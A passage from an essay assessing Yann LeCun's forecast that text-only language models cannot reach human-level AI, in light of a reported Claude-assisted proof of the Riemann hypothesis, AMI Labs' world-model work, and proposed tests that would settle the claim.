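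### How the forecast stands at the end of 2026

Language-centred systems have meanwhile done things that few people expected. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The organisation that develops Lean ran the check within a day and reported "full confidence" in the result.

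Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three more verifications by professional mathematicians. They also note that OpenAI claimed in September to have solved another famous open problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

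Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. The proof is therefore evidence of very great ability in one subject, with some human direction.

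LeCun can fit this into his view, since he has said that language models handle sequences of symbols well, and a formal proof is a sequence of symbols. In March, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he told Wired that they were becoming "really good at generating code" but would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". However, in 2022 he and Browning described such systems' understanding as shallow, which is hard to reconcile with the proof, at least in mathematics. The proof also counts against a claim in a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which IT之家 reported alongside LeCun's argument. Zahavy holds that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that an AI system should acquire physical intuition in a simulated world before it derives formulas.

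The proof does not strictly refute LeCun's forecast, which is about systems trained on text alone, because Claude models also train on images and by trial and error. The images probably contributed little to a proof about prime numbers. Trial and error may have mattered more, because a model can learn from an automatic check that an attempt has failed, and that information was not in its training text. The weaknesses of cars and robots don't confirm the forecast either, since those machines also learn from cameras and other sensors.

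Understanding AI points out that progress has been uneven. In the last year, models improved enormously at programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but they don't seem close to transforming the work of lawyers, architects or salespeople. Most of that work happens in words and on computers, so a lack of sensory data probably doesn't explain the difference.

### What LeCun's wording rules out

LeCun says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. That could be true even if a text-only system surpassed every mathematician, because the system might still fall short of people at other tasks. It could also be true if a model that learns from video or robots as well as text reached human level next year, or if the economic effects that Patel expects came about.

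At the RAISE Summit in July, according to The Next Web, he extended the objection to models that receive images converted into tokens and mixed with text. His forecast then covers today's leading models, but the byte count no longer supports it, because the supply of images and video is close to unlimited. The objection is now about how a system represents what it sees. In November he was answering a different claim, that superintelligence had already arrived. Imperatrice (2026), in *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, had also read the proof as a sign that superintelligence was on its way. The lack of a robot as capable as an eight-year-old gives good reason to doubt that machines have overtaken people in everything, but little reason to think they never will.

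A forecast that something will never happen can be proved false, but waiting can't prove it true. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, made a riskier forecast in October, when he told an NDTV conference that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. His forecast has a date but no agreed test, because researchers disagree about what would count as superintelligence.

LeCun could restate his narrow claim as a forecast that, by the end of 2030, no system trained only on text will match ordinary adults at predicting what happens in everyday physical situations that are new to it. The test would use only written questions and answers, so it would be fair to a system that can't process images. The leading developers no longer train their best models on text alone, so somebody would have to build a large text-only model for the test.

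Testing the broader claim requires a robot. LeCun might predict that by the end of 2030, no machine controlled by a language model with images converted into tokens will manage nine out of ten household chores that an eight-year-old can do, in a home it has never entered, after one spoken explanation of each. If such a machine passed, he would be wrong that this approach can't produce that ability. If it failed and a system of the kind he recommends passed, he would have strong support. If both failed, the test would show that housework is difficult for machines, but it wouldn't favor either approach.

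### AMI Labs

LeCun now has money at stake in the answer. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (for Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop the alternative he recommends, world models. These are systems like V-JEPA 2 that learn to predict events in the physical world. The company also wants its systems to plan and to have a lasting memory. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports a first funding round of $1.03 billion, which valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money. Nvidia and Samsung are among the investors.

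The company is not close to releasing a product. Alexandre LeBrun, its chief executive, said it was starting with fundamental research and should not be expected to release something within three months, as an ordinary AI start-up might. In March, LeCun gave no date for its first world model. LeBrun also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, so a test of LeCun's forecast should specify how a system learns rather than rely on its maker's label.

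AMI Labs's position may be milder than its founder's. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* describes a shift away from saying that language models will not be enough and towards presenting world models as a complementary path to harder tasks. A company can sell robotics or factory software on that basis without settling whether text could lead to human-level AI.

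This is a reason to give LeCun's confidence less weight than that of an equally expert person with nothing to gain. The difference should not be very large, because he made the same case in 2022, three years before he founded the company, although he was already promoting the research approach it now uses. His opponents have interests too. Wang and Musk both run large AI projects, and Alpöge announced his proof in the week Anthropic's shares began trading.

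These interests don't affect whether the premises are true. LeCun's ownership of AMI Labs doesn't change how many bits a nerve fibre carries, and Alpöge's employer doesn't change whether a proof checker accepts a proof. LeCun says AMI's video models can already recognise when something impossible happens on screen. An outside group could test them on IntPhys 2, and the score would be better evidence than his confidence or his investors' money.
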